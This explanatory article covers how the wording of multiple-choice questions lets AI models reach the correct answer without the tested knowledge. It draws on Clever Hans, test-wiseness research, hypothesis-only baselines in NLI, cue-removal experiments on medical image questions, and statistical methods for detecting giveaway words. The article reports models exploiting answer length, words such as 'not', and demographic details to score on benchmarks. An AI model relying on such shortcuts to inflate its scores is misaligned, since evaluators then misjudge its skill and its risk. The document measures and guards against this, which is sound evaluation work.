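# How the wording of multiple-choice questions gives away answers to AI models

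## What does it mean for a question to give away its own answer?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions because a program can grade the answers quickly and unambiguously. People then treat the score as a measure of something beyond the test, such as how much medicine a model knows or whether it can follow what happens in a video. But when the wording of a question points to the correct answer, a model can pick that answer without knowing the medicine or watching the video, which makes the score unreliable.

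A test question about Charles Dickens's *Hard Times* gives away its own answer. It asks what the book is about and offers four options: modern international finance, twentieth-century life, a strong man's adventures, and "the difficult life of a factory worker". Someone who has never read the book can get this right, because "difficult" means "hard" and no other option echoes the title. Allan included the hint deliberately, in a 1992 test of how well learners of English spot such hints. *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness and the English Listening Test Scores* (Tsuchihira, 2008) reprints the question.

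The *stem* states the question, and the *options* are the four possible answers. The correct option is the *key*, and the other three are *distractors*. The *chance level*, which is the accuracy expected from picking an option at random, is 25% here. Some questions also include *evidence*, which is an image, passage, recording or video that the test-taker is meant to consult before answering.

### Three kinds of benchmark

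Whether it is a problem that the text alone leads to the key depends on what the test is for.

*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) includes a sample question from a university pharmacy course about which cells are part of the adaptive immune system. The options are plasma cells, monocytes, macrophages and mast cells. Anyone who has learned some immunology should be able to answer a *knowledge item* like this from the stem and options alone, so a model that does so is not suspicious. The only doubt is how the model reached its answer. The options also change from one question to the next, which limits how much a single word in the stem can give away. In the Dickens question, "hard" was useful only because "difficult" was one of the options.

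In an *evidence item*, the text alone should not be enough to answer the question. Tsuchihira's students also sat a listening exam, in which they heard a woman explain a lecture on volcanoes under the Antarctic ice to a man who had been at the dentist. One question asked why the man had asked about the lecture, and the correct answer was that he couldn't attend. Students could easily guess this without the recording, because people who ask what a lecture was about have usually missed it. Neither grammar nor repeated wording gives the answer away, but being able to guess it from ordinary knowledge of how people behave is already a fault in a listening test. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of video benchmarks, describes the same weakness in badly built items, where the language alone makes one option far more probable than the rest. Other items need only a single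 frame of the video. The usual accuracy figure combines results on all of these items with results on questions that do require watching.

*Fixed-label items* all share the same options, such as yes and no, or true and false. *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) gathers nineteen benchmarks of this type, on subjects from moral judgment to legal reasoning, with between two and seven options each. In these items, a word in the stem can predict the answer by itself. If the correct answer to most questions containing "never" is "no", a model can gain points by answering "no" whenever it sees "never", without matching the word against anything else.

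A benchmark can belong to more than one of these kinds. For example, a yes-or-no question about a photograph is an evidence item with fixed labels, so it can have both faults.

### Cues, artifacts and shortcuts

A *cue* is any feature of the text that predicts the key better than chance. Many cues come from *artifacts*, which are regularities left in a benchmark by the way it was made. For instance, exam writers tend to take more care over the key than over the distractors, so grammatical mistakes are more common in the distractors. A *shortcut* is a way of using cues to find the key without the knowledge or skill being tested. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 uses the word more broadly, for any unintended strategy that raises scores without progress on the intended capability.

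A cue differs from a shortcut because a benchmark can contain a cue that no model uses. Analyzing the questions can show that "never" goes with "no", but it is harder to establish whether a particular model relies on that link. Pacchiardi and colleagues found strong cues in several of their nineteen benchmarks, but they describe their evidence that large language models exploit them as inconclusive.

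Some cues are in the options alone. Zotos and colleagues give the example of Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo. If Paris is the correct answer, a test-taker can find it by choosing the most famous name, whatever the stem was. They tested this strategy on three sets of science questions, using Wikipedia to estimate how prevalent each option was. Always choosing the most prevalent option scored up to 9.0% above random guessing. When the stem "Which of the following is an African capital?" is included, the strongest association shifts to Antananarivo, but this isn't a giveaway, because the stem is supposed to determine the answer.

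Other cues are in the stem alone, and these matter mostly for fixed-label items, where "never" can point to "no". Still others appear only when the stem and options are read together. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for medical teachers, has a stem that begins "The easiest way to get an update on medical information is" and offers books, medical journals, guidelines, the internet and newspapers. The verb "is" calls for a singular answer, and "the internet" is the only singular option. Another example comes from SciQ, a public collection of science questions. Paid online workers without special expertise wrote many of its distractors. The question asks which type of tree is dominant in temperate forests, and the options are fungus, vines, deciduous and shrubs. Only "deciduous" describes a tree. A check that hides the stem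 would catch the Paris cue but could easily miss both of these.

### When using the wording is fair

The same medical guide contains an item that a student can solve using either medical knowledge or clues in the question. A 20-year-old arrives with abdominal pain, fatigue, vomiting, great thirst and frequent urination, and is drowsy and dry on examination. The student must choose what the blood test will show: low glucose, high glucose, normal glucose, low calcium or metabolic alkalosis (blood that is too alkaline).

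Suppose a question describes a patient with untreated diabetes and offers five options, three of which are that the patient's glucose is low, normal or high. A doctor who recognizes the diabetes chooses high glucose. The doctor relies heavily on the wording of the stem, but this is legitimate because the same details would help in diagnosing a real patient. A student who knows no medicine can still reason that one of the three glucose options must be true of any patient, so if only one option is correct, the other two can be eliminated. This raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in five to one in three. It is only exam skill, because real patients don't come with a list of options. The purest case is a stem that ends in "an", where a student who knows English articles but no medicine can rule out every option that doesn't begin with a vowel sound.

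Roughly, a question gives away its own answer when the regularity that points to the answer holds only on the exam paper and not in the world. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar distinction for AI models, separating background knowledge about the world, which may be a justifiable part of understanding language, from learned statistical irregularities in the data. American medical examiners, in guidance quoted by the teaching site Faculty Focus, tell exam writers that the probability of a correct answer should depend on expertise in the topic and not on expertise in test-taking.

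Some cases are harder to classify. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) deals with legal questions where a reader who knows the field may be able to pick out the one option that sounds like real law without seeing the stem. That takes legal knowledge, but the benchmark was meant to measure legal reasoning. A model may also infer the question from the options and answer it. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, treats this as mostly harmless. It flags a shortcut only when models find the correct answer from the options and also infer the wrong question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) likewise finds that some success from options alone is shallow and some draws on the skills the question was meant to assess. This leniency seems right for knowledge items but would be wrong for evidence items, because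 a model that has inferred the question still hasn't looked at the picture.

### A horse, exam technique and sentence pairs

The standard cautionary tale is about Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher. Hans seemed to read, count and do sums, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes varying what the people around the horse knew. When he showed Hans cards with numbers on them, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner could also see the number, but in only 8% of 49 trials if nobody else present could see it. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioner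 knew the total.

Tests with large blinders pointed to a visual cue. Hans answered only 2 of 35 questions correctly when he certainly could not see the questioner, but 89% when he could. Pfungst eventually found the cue in von Osten's posture. After setting a problem, a questioner bent forward very slightly, and the horse began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and the horse stopped. These movements were involuntary. Hans was skilled at reading people, and only a test that withheld some of the information he usually had could distinguish that skill from arithmetic.

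Exam writers can be just as unaware of the clues they give. Carter (1986), in *Test‐Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, gave seventh-grade students deliberately faulty questions and found that they were quite good at using the secondary clues. The teachers' comments suggested that they did not know they were providing such clues.

Psychologists call this skill *test-wiseness*. The idea dates back at least to the 1940s, but the usual definition comes from Millman, Bishop and Ebel, who in 1965 described it as a person's "capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test", or of the situation in which they take it, to get a high score. They added that it is logically independent of knowing the subject. *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness* (Nguyen, 2003) reprints their outline of the skill. Part of it applies to any exam, such as managing time or guessing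 when wrong answers aren't penalized. Another part exploits the question writer's habits, and includes looking for resemblances between the stem and an option, as in the Dickens item. Nguyen objects that the definition doesn't fit the outline, since one of the listed strategies is to cross out options the test-taker knows to be wrong, which takes some knowledge of the subject. This is a good objection, and the legal questions raise the same difficulty in separating test-wiseness from subject knowledge.

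It is less certain how much test-wiseness adds to real scores. Among 67 Japanese university students, Tsuchihira found a correlation of 0.38 between test-wiseness and listening scores, which means the two shared about 15% of their variation. But the test-wiseness test had poor internal consistency (0.39, where 1 is perfect), and Tsuchihira acknowledges that better readers of English may have understood more of its questions.

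The idea became prominent in AI research in 2018 through a task called natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must use the premise as evidence to label the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). These three labels are the same for every question. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) hid the premise and trained a simple classifier to predict the label using only single words and pairs of neighboring words in the hypothesis. On SNLI, a large and popular dataset, the classifier was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied successor, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, where always choosing the most common label would have scored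 about 35%.

The reason was how people had written the hypotheses. Online workers saw a photo caption and had to write one sentence for each label, quickly and many times over, and they fell into habits. For a true sentence, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose or a detail, and for a false one they often used "nobody" or "no". The instructions may have encouraged some of this. In their worked example, the caption described two dogs running through a field, and the entailed sentence mentioned animals outdoors. Both "animals" and "outdoors" turned out to be strong signs of entailment across the dataset.

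Poliak and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ten datasets in the same year. On six of them, their classifier scored higher than always giving the most common label would. On one, it reached 86.6% without the premise, while the best published system had scored 80.6%. On the other four, it did no better than the most common label. Labels in one of those four were so uneven that always giving the same answer scored 85.3%, which shows that random guessing can be far too low a baseline when the labels are fixed.

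None of this proves that the full models of the time, which saw both sentences, relied on the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the SNLI test questions by whether their simple classifier had answered them correctly. The best of the three full models they tested scored 93.4% on the questions the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. We would expect this gap if the model relied on cues, though the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

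### What an inflated score does

The problem has persisted since 2018, though models and benchmarks have changed a great deal. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a small language model trained on the options alone does well on unseen questions from popular benchmarks. For GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two well-known tests of expert knowledge, it also compares multiple-choice rankings with rankings based on answers that models wrote in their own words. Several commercial chat models ranked higher on written answers, and some models with downloadable weights ranked markedly lower. Cues may not explain all of these changes, because choosing an answer and producing one are different tasks, but someone who relied on the multiple-choice rankings could still have chosen the wrong model.

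According to shash42, shortcuts are harmful even if current models aren't using them, because models eventually will. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers tune their models and methods to raise the score, and the easiest way to raise it is often a shortcut. People then credit a model or training method with a skill it hasn't shown.

The stakes are higher when developers use multiple-choice questions to judge whether a model knows things that would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. If cues inflate the score, the model looks more dangerous than it is, and its developer may restrict it unnecessarily. Scores are harder to interpret after a developer has trained a model to forget such material. The score may stay high because the model still uses the cues, making the training look like a failure. Or the training may have damaged the model's ability to use cues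 but left its knowledge intact, so the score falls and the model wrongly appears safe.

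## Which features of a question's wording can point to the answer?

Some cues are visible within a single question. Others appear only across many questions, when the same word or type of question keeps occurring with the same answer. A person sitting an exam relies mostly on cues within questions, because one exam has too few questions for the wider patterns to show. A model trained on thousands of questions from one benchmark can learn both kinds of cue.

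### Cues within a single question

Grammar is the simplest example. WGU Labs, which is building an AI system that writes test questions, gives an item about FERPA, the American law on the privacy of student records. The stem reads "Under FERPA, a student's birth date is an example of an", and the options are directory information, education record and confidential file. Only "education record" starts with a vowel sound, as "an" requires, so a student can choose it without knowing what FERPA is. A writer can easily make this mistake by finishing the stem with the correct answer in mind and adding the wrong options afterwards. It can't happen when the stem is a complete question, because no option has to continue the sentence.

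The key may also repeat words from the stem. Another WGU Labs item concerns a child with a Section 504 plan, which lists the adjustments an American school makes for a pupil with a disability. The plan allows extended time on tests, and the child asks for it during a math quiz. The key is to provide the extended time exactly as listed in the 504 plan. The distractors are to wait and see whether the child struggles, or to adjust the time informally. Only the key repeats "extended time" and "504 plan", so a student can find it by matching words. It is also the only option that sounds like official procedure, and WGU Labs gives this as the reason students guessed it so easily.

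Test specialists call this kind of echo a *clang association*. Automatic question generators can produce it too. *Modeling of Item-Difficulty for Ontology-based MCQs* (2016) describes a program that builds questions from a structured database of concepts. In one computing question, "string" appeared in both the stem and the key, which made the question easier than it should have been. The program's difficulty estimate didn't check for such faults. These echoes are likely in technical subjects, where a thing's name often describes what it does.

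Sometimes few of the options are the type of thing the stem asks for. *The frequency of item writing flaws in multiple-choice questions* (Tarrant, Knierim and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a question about the most appropriate drug treatment in which only one or two options are drugs. The SciQ question about trees, with fungus and vines among its distractors, has the same fault. Writers add filler options because three equally plausible distractors are hard to invent. Zotos and colleagues note that SciQ's workers could also accept distractors that a small machine-learning model suggested.

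An unusually specific detail can also point to the answer. Suppose a question shows a chest X-ray and asks for the diagnosis. The stem mentions that the patient spent thirty years stripping old pipe insulation, and one option is asbestosis. Anyone who associates old insulation with asbestos can answer without looking at the X-ray. The detail would be good evidence in a clinic or in a question about occupational disease, but it is a cue here because the question is meant to test X-ray reading. Writers who base questions on real cases can introduce such cues just by keeping the patient's history intact.

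In the extreme case, the stem states the finding the solver is supposed to make. Whether this gives away the answer depends on the distractors. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical questions with images, reprints an item whose stem states that a foreign body is visible in an abdominal X-ray. The options are bullet fragments, a filter in a large vein, metal hardware in the spine and swallowed metal. All four are foreign bodies, so the statement rules out none of them. If the three distractors had been diseases, the same statement would have given away the answer.

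Negative stems, such as "Which of these is not a sign of dehydration?", are common because they are quick to write. The writer can take three true signs from any textbook and needs to come up with only one false one. Tarrant and colleagues point out that writers often make the false one too obvious, to avoid any dispute about the answer. If the options are thirst, dark urine, dizziness and a sprained ankle, the solver can choose the odd one out.

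### Cues across many questions

When the answer choices are fixed labels, a single word such as "never" or "nobody" can predict the answer. These words are common in false sentences because the fastest way to write a false sentence is to negate a true one. A solver that knows this can guess that "Nobody is outside" is false.

Even when the options vary, a word can point to one answer by association. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about the patient to some questions that GPT-5.4-mini had answered correctly. In one, the model had diagnosed a rare tumor in a woman with breathlessness, weight loss and a cough. When the researchers added that she identified as Black, the answer changed to sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and the model's explanation included her race as a reason. In another, adding that the patient was uninsured changed the answer from sarcoidosis to tuberculosis. In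 a third, adding that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter changed the answer from one parasitic disease to another that is common in different regions, although the stem included no travel history.

The researchers chose these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how often this happens. In each case, the association led the model to a wrong answer. If the associated disease had been the correct answer, the model would have been marked right for relying on the same association.

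Questions of one type may mostly have the same answer. Suppose a program turns lists of the objects in photographs into questions such as "Is there a dog in this picture?" The lists contain only objects that are present, so unless the program also asks about absent objects, the answer is always yes. A model can then learn to answer yes to every question that begins "Is there a". The same problem occurs to a lesser degree when a template produces mostly one answer, or when one diagnosis dominates a medical dataset.

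Differences in style become cues when people build a benchmark from several sources. If the true statements come from an encyclopedia and paid workers write the false ones, a model can separate them by how formal they sound. Style can also help indirectly, by revealing where a question came from. Wang and colleagues report that the correct answer is longer than every other option in 38.5% of questions in MedThinkVQA, a benchmark of medical cases, but in only 22.3% of those in the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Both have five options, so the longest would be correct about 20% of the time if length were unrelated to correctness. A model that recognizes a question's source from its style can therefore use it to predict whether the longest option is likely to be correct.

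Language models that write questions have their own patterns of wording, and one model can repeat a pattern across thousands of items. In an item from WGU Labs' system, a child tells a teacher about being hit at home. The key, to report it immediately through the school's official process, is longer and sounds more professional than either distractor. WGU Labs tested the system's questions on students who knew little about the subjects. Hiding the stem made little difference to their scores, which suggests that the options gave away most of the answers.

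Using AI to write questions doesn't necessarily remove older cues either. Zotos and colleagues found that distractors written by language models often had patterns of prevalence similar to those in distractors written by people, so choosing the most famous name may still work. Having a teacher check the questions may not be enough. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which Menze, Radović and Seidel conclude that AI assistance increases writing flaws through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

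### MedQA-MM: medical questions with images

Wang and colleagues examined how such cues affect scores on 7,706 questions that are meant to require an image. The questions come from picture quizzes in two medical journals, the study platform AMBOSS, and the health and medicine portions of three AI benchmarks (MedThinkVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU).

They began with a checklist of possible cues, based on education research about exam writing. It covers the options, the stem, text and markings inside the image, visible medical devices, and patterns across a whole dataset. The part about stems has fourteen entries, including specific details, negation and answers that appear word for word in the stem. Several others are particular to medicine:

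- The stem names an earlier diagnosis or operation that identifies what the image will show.
- It says when a treatment took place, which can reveal the finding in the same way.
- It follows a familiar exam pattern in which one classic clue settles the diagnosis.
- It mentions the patient's race, job or housing when these have no bearing on the answer.

A vague stem can also help give away the answer. If the stem doesn't make the task clear, the solver has to work it out by comparing the options, so any faults in the options matter more.

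Each of these features is appropriate in some questions. A mention of an earlier operation, for instance, belongs in a question about recovery from surgery. Wang and colleagues therefore treated a match with the checklist as grounds for suspicion and looked for stronger evidence. They used rules and GPT-5.4 to flag candidates, then tested models with parts of the questions withheld. They also edited some questions to remove a suspected cue without changing the correct answer, and medical experts reviewed a sample of the edits.

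The table shows average accuracy across 13 setups of models with downloadable weights. Some setups use the same model with and without extended reasoning.

| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, stem and options | 62.63% |
| Stem and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

Random guessing would score about 22%. In a *blind test*, which withholds the image, the models' accuracy fell by less than nine points, so they kept nearly four-fifths of their advantage over guessing. When models had only the options, adding the stem raised accuracy by 24 points, compared with 14 for adding the image instead.

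A score of 63% on these questions can't be taken as a measure of how well a model reads medical images. But poor wording doesn't necessarily account for the whole 54%, because a model with medical knowledge can legitimately reason from symptoms described in the stem. The result also doesn't show that models ignore the image when they have it.

Scores also differed greatly between question sources. Wang and colleagues trained a model to answer from the stem and options alone. On questions it hadn't seen, it scored 34% for MedXpertQA-MM and 88% for AMBOSS.

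Their most direct test of wording in the stem used 302 questions that included personal details such as race, occupation, substance use or housing. They removed the details or made them more general, then compared the answers of 17 model setups before and after the edit. Average accuracy fell by only 1.29 points for the Qwen3.5 models and changed by less than 0.3 points for the other three families. The details appeared most often in the explanations of the MedGemma models, which Google trained for medicine. Those models' accuracy rose slightly after the edit, which suggests that a cue can appear in a model's explanation even when its answer doesn't depend on it.

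Edits to the options had larger effects. Lengthening a distractor so that the key was no longer the longest option lowered average accuracy by 6.58 points across 306 questions. Removing conspicuous words such as "only" and "never" from distractors lowered it by 3.50 points, and removing phrases about place or direction that made the key stand out lowered it by 4.77 points. After the length edit, models chose the lengthened distractor 9.47 points more often and the unedited distractors less often, which suggests that they were using length as a cue and not just finding the questions harder. GPT-5.4 lost only 1.8 points from the length edit, while the small Qwen3.5-2B lost 10.7.

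Wang and colleagues didn't test most of the fourteen stem cues separately, so their results don't show that stems matter less than options. For words that the stem shares with an option, they report only an association from an audit of GPT-5.4, with an odds ratio of 1.97, where 1 would mean no association. They present this as a reason to run controlled edits, not as proof that the repetition changed any answers.

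Text inside an image can also reveal the correct answer. One question about a patient with heart disease included a picture of a table containing the words "Dystrophic calcification", which was the answer. The model cited the table and got the question right, but chose a different answer when the researchers removed the images. Such cases were rare. The researchers found 65 high-risk ones and could repair only 15 by editing the image.

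The final set, MedQA-MM, contains 1,000 hard questions selected because they seemed to require the image, some of which were repaired. Accuracy without the image fell to 5.21%, and accuracy from the options alone to 12.33%. Both are well below random guessing, so besides removing helpful cues, the selection probably favored questions whose text leads models to a wrong answer. With everything available, models scored 26.59%, slightly less than the 28.47% they scored without the stem. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 32 of 300 wrong answers as cases where the stem had overridden decisive evidence in the image. Some of the remaining difficulty comes from faulty questions. Medical experts reviewed another 70 errors and attributed 29 mainly to problems with the question or its data.

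### Writing flaws in exams for people

Education researchers have been counting writing flaws in multiple-choice questions for decades. Tarrant and colleagues collected 2,770 questions that a Hong Kong nursing department had used between 2001 and 2005. Four reviewers checked each question for 19 types of flaw and found at least one flaw in 46.2% of the questions.

*The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* (Moore, 2026) sorts the same 19 flaws by their expected effect. Cue-giving flaws should make a question easier, and confusing ones should make it harder. Structural flaws change the task and could do either.

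| Flaw | Share of nursing questions | Moore's category |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or unclear wording | 7.5% | Confusing |
| Negative stem | 6.9% | Confusing |
| Implausible distractors | 6.6% | Structural |
| Unnecessary information in the stem | 6.1% | Confusing |
| More than one correct answer, or none | 5.6% | Structural |
| Key is the longest option | 4.8% | Cue-giving |
| Logical cue in the stem | 4.6% | Cue-giving |
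| Words repeated in stem and key | 4.0% | Cue-giving |
| Stem doesn't ask a clear question | 3.1% | Confusing |
| Options are a series of true-or-false statements | 2.8% | Structural |
| "All of the above" | 1.8% | Structural |
| Vague terms such as "frequently" | 1.7% | Confusing |
| Absolute terms such as "always" | 1.7% | Structural |
| "None of the above" | 1.0% | Structural |
| Options out of numerical or time order | 0.9% | Confusing |
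| Blank in the middle of the stem | 0.5% | Structural |
| Options that combine several answers | 0.3% | Structural |
| Grammatical cue | 0.3% | Cue-giving |
| Key combines the elements that recur most across the options | 0.2% | Cue-giving |

Grammatical cues, the standard example in guides for exam writers, appeared in only eight questions. Repeated words were 14 times as common. Flaws were more common in questions that tested recall or basic comprehension (48.9%) than in those that asked students to apply or analyze what they knew (18.6%). Questions from commercial question banks were about as likely to be flawed as those written by teachers. Tarrant and colleagues blame the flaws on a lack of training and too little time for review, and suggest that writing in a second language may explain some of the unclear wording.

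Professionally written questions also contain these cues. Moore used a program to check 653 retired questions from the American medical licensing exam and found repeated words in 14.2% and logical cues in 10.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the nursing ones, because the program tends to flag more flaws than human experts do. AI benchmarks have similar faults. *BenchMarker* flagged at least two writing flaws in 43% of the questions it checked from ARC, a set of school science questions.

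Flawed questions have mixed effects on students' results. Tarrant and Ware (2008), in *The impact of item-writing flaws in multiple-choice questions on student achievement*, scored ten nursing exams twice, once with every question and once with only the unflawed ones. With every question included, 94.3% of students passed and 14.5% scored at least 80%. On the unflawed questions alone, 90.6% passed and 20.9% scored at least 80%. The flaws seem to have helped some weak students pass while lowering strong students' scores. But Tarrant and colleagues cite evidence that flaws hurt weak students at one American medical school, where 10–15% of those who failed would have passed without the flawed questions.

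Results for individual flaws may explain some of the disagreement. *The Impact of Item-Writing Flaws on Difficulty and Discrimination* (Schmucker and Moore, 2025) analyzed 7,126 school science and math questions using answers from 448,000 students. On its scale of estimated difficulty, where most questions fall between −2 and 2, questions were 0.44 easier when the key was the longest option and 0.36 easier when they included "all of the above." Questions with negative stems were 0.41 harder. Those with grammatical cues, which should help students, were 0.46 harder, perhaps because mismatched grammar confuses more students than it helps. The total number of flaws was almost unrelated to difficulty, as we would expect if some flaws make questions easier and others make them harder.

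Moore's later study found little sign that cues helped people. Across the medical licensing questions and one set each in math and computer science, questions with confusing flaws took 14–29% longer to answer, while cue-giving flaws had no significant effect on response time. Cue-giving flaws also had no significant overall effect on difficulty in the medical or math questions, the two sets where Moore could measure difficulty from students' answers. Cues may still have helped the students who noticed them, since the program can detect a repeated word but not whether anyone used it.

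## How do researchers find words that predict the correct answer?

The simplest method is to take a word, find every question that contains it, and count how often those questions have the same answer. But a benchmark contains thousands of different words. Some will appear with the same answer by chance, and others will predict an answer too weakly to notice alone but be useful in combination.

### The word "not" in a test of arguments

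In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) started from a suspiciously high score. Each question in their benchmark gives a claim, a reason for it, and two possible assumptions, one of which connects the reason to the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

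BERT, an early language model, scored 77% in the best of 20 training runs, while people without training averaged about 80%. All but one of the systems in an earlier competition had failed to get past 60%. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT knew enough about monopolies and search engines to do this by reasoning, so they looked for words that were more common in the keys than in the distractors. They described each word with three numbers:

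- *Applicability* (α) is the number of questions in which the word appears in one option but not the other.
- *Productivity* (π) is the share of those questions in which the option containing the word is the key. If there are c such keys, π = c / α.
- *Coverage* (ξ) is the share of all n questions to which the word applies, so ξ = α / n.

Questions with the word in both options don't count, because the word can't help to choose between them. With two options, a word helps predict the answer if its productivity is above 0.5.

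The strongest single word was "not", with a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64. Someone who always chose the option with "not", and guessed when both options or neither had it, would get about 57% right (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). That is well below BERT's score, and the productivity of "not" was only 0.52 in the test data. But many other cues also helped, including "is", "do", "are", "cannot" and "will not". On the questions that were easy for BERT, it relied on "not" less than simpler models did, which suggests that it had learned when to ignore the word and use other cues.

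Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the options alone, and its best score was 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. They concluded that cues accounted for all of the 77%. This arithmetic is loose because it combines the best results from separate sets of runs, but their next experiment provides much stronger evidence.

The researchers made a mirrored copy of every question by reversing the claim, which makes the other option correct. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right assumption is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each pair of options appears twice with opposite answers, so any rule based only on the options gets one question right and the other wrong. A model that followed the argument would switch its answer when the claim changed. BERT, trained on the original questions, scored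 53% at best on the mirrored set and 50% on average.

The word "not" was also highly predictive of the correct answer in another benchmark. Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, studied questions that give a false statement, such as "He drinks apple", and ask which of three sentences explains why it makes no sense. The correct answer in that case is that an apple "can not be drunk". The next most predictive word was "to". RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 82% to 85% from the options alone, compared with 33% for guessing.

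### From options to stems

In both benchmarks the cue was in the options, but the same counts work for stems when every question has the same possible answers. Applicability is then the number of stems that contain the word, productivity is the share of those stems that have the most common answer among them, and coverage is the share of all stems that contain the word. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 200 of them contain "never", and the answer to 150 of those is "no". Then "never" has an applicability of 200, a productivity of 0.75 and a coverage of 0.2. The productivity should be compared with the share of "no" answers in the whole benchmark. If that is also 0.75, "never" doesn't help predict the answer.

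These counts are of little use for stems when the options vary from question to question. They also don't reveal a tendency for the key to repeat a word from the stem, since the repeated word is different each time. To find that cue, a researcher has to count how often the key repeats any word from the stem.

Researchers need to rank the words they find by importance, and the most reliable words are often rare. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted words in the hypotheses of SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset. The hypothesis serves as the stem because it is the statement the model has to judge. Hypotheses with the word "motion" were labeled "definitely true" 97% of the time, but the word appeared only 32 times. Those with "sleeping" were labeled "definitely false" 84% of the time, and the word appeared 1,747 times, so it affects far more answers.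 They therefore kept every word that appeared with one label at least 80% of the time and sorted them by frequency.

The researchers also had three language models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) write new hypotheses, following nearly the same instructions as the original human writers. The models' word choices gave away the labels more than the people's did. GPT-4 used "swimming" 16,281 times, 92% of them in false sentences, because saying that people are "swimming in a pool" contradicts almost any photo caption. Using only the ten most informative words, a simple word-counting classifier scored above 60% on each machine-written dataset. On the human-written one, it barely beat always giving the most common label.

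The cues also carried over between datasets. Proebsting and Poliak trained the classifier on the human-written hypotheses and let it use every word. It scored 64% on new human-written hypotheses and 82% on GPT-4's. A list of giveaway words from an old benchmark may therefore be a useful first check on a new one, even one written by a machine.

### Ruling out coincidence

A cutoff such as 80% is arbitrary, and a word that appears in only three stems, all with the answer "yes", passes it even though three stems are weak evidence. Researchers have often ranked words by *pointwise mutual information*, which compares how common an answer is when a word is present with how common it is overall, but a word that appears only once can also rank first.

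Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard significance test that takes account of both how far a word leans toward one answer and how often it appears:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of stems containing the word, p̂ is the share of those stems with a given answer, and p0 is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the answer. The denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in p̂, so z measures how far p̂ is from p0 as a multiple of that size.

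For example, a word might appear in 100 yes-or-no questions, 65 of which have the answer "yes", in a benchmark with equal numbers of each answer. The share of "yes" answers is then 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15 higher than expected. Chance alone would typically shift this share by √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, so z = 0.15 / 0.05 = 3. An excess at least this large would happen by chance about once in 740 times.

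That is good evidence only if the researcher chose the word in advance, rather than finding it by searching through thousands. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words from SNLI. With an ordinary 1% threshold, about 280 would pass by luck even if none were related to the answer. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. A word then passes only if the probability of getting its result by luck is below about one in 2.8 million, which takes a z of roughly 5. Our word with 65 "yes" answers out of 100 would fail, and it would need 75 to pass.

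*CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a benchmark of plausible and implausible commonsense statements, includes this check. The researchers ignored words that appeared fewer than 20 times, applied the correction, and flagged 83 of 3,852 words. They judged the effect on the benchmark small because the flagged words weren't frequent.

The result depends heavily on the size of the benchmark. With the threshold for 28,000 words, a word that appears in 10,000 stems is flagged if just 52.5% of the answers are "yes", while a word in 20 stems would not be flagged even if every answer were "yes". The test can therefore miss strong cues in a small benchmark and flag cues in a huge one that barely help. A high z makes it unlikely that a link is due to chance, but productivity and coverage better indicate how many points the link is worth.

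The words "for", "to", "there" and "near" had among the highest z values in SNLI. They are common words mildly associated with one label, so a ranking by pointwise mutual information would place them far down the list. Gardner and colleagues also report that models trained on such data favor the same label when given one of these words alone, though a single word is a very unnatural input.

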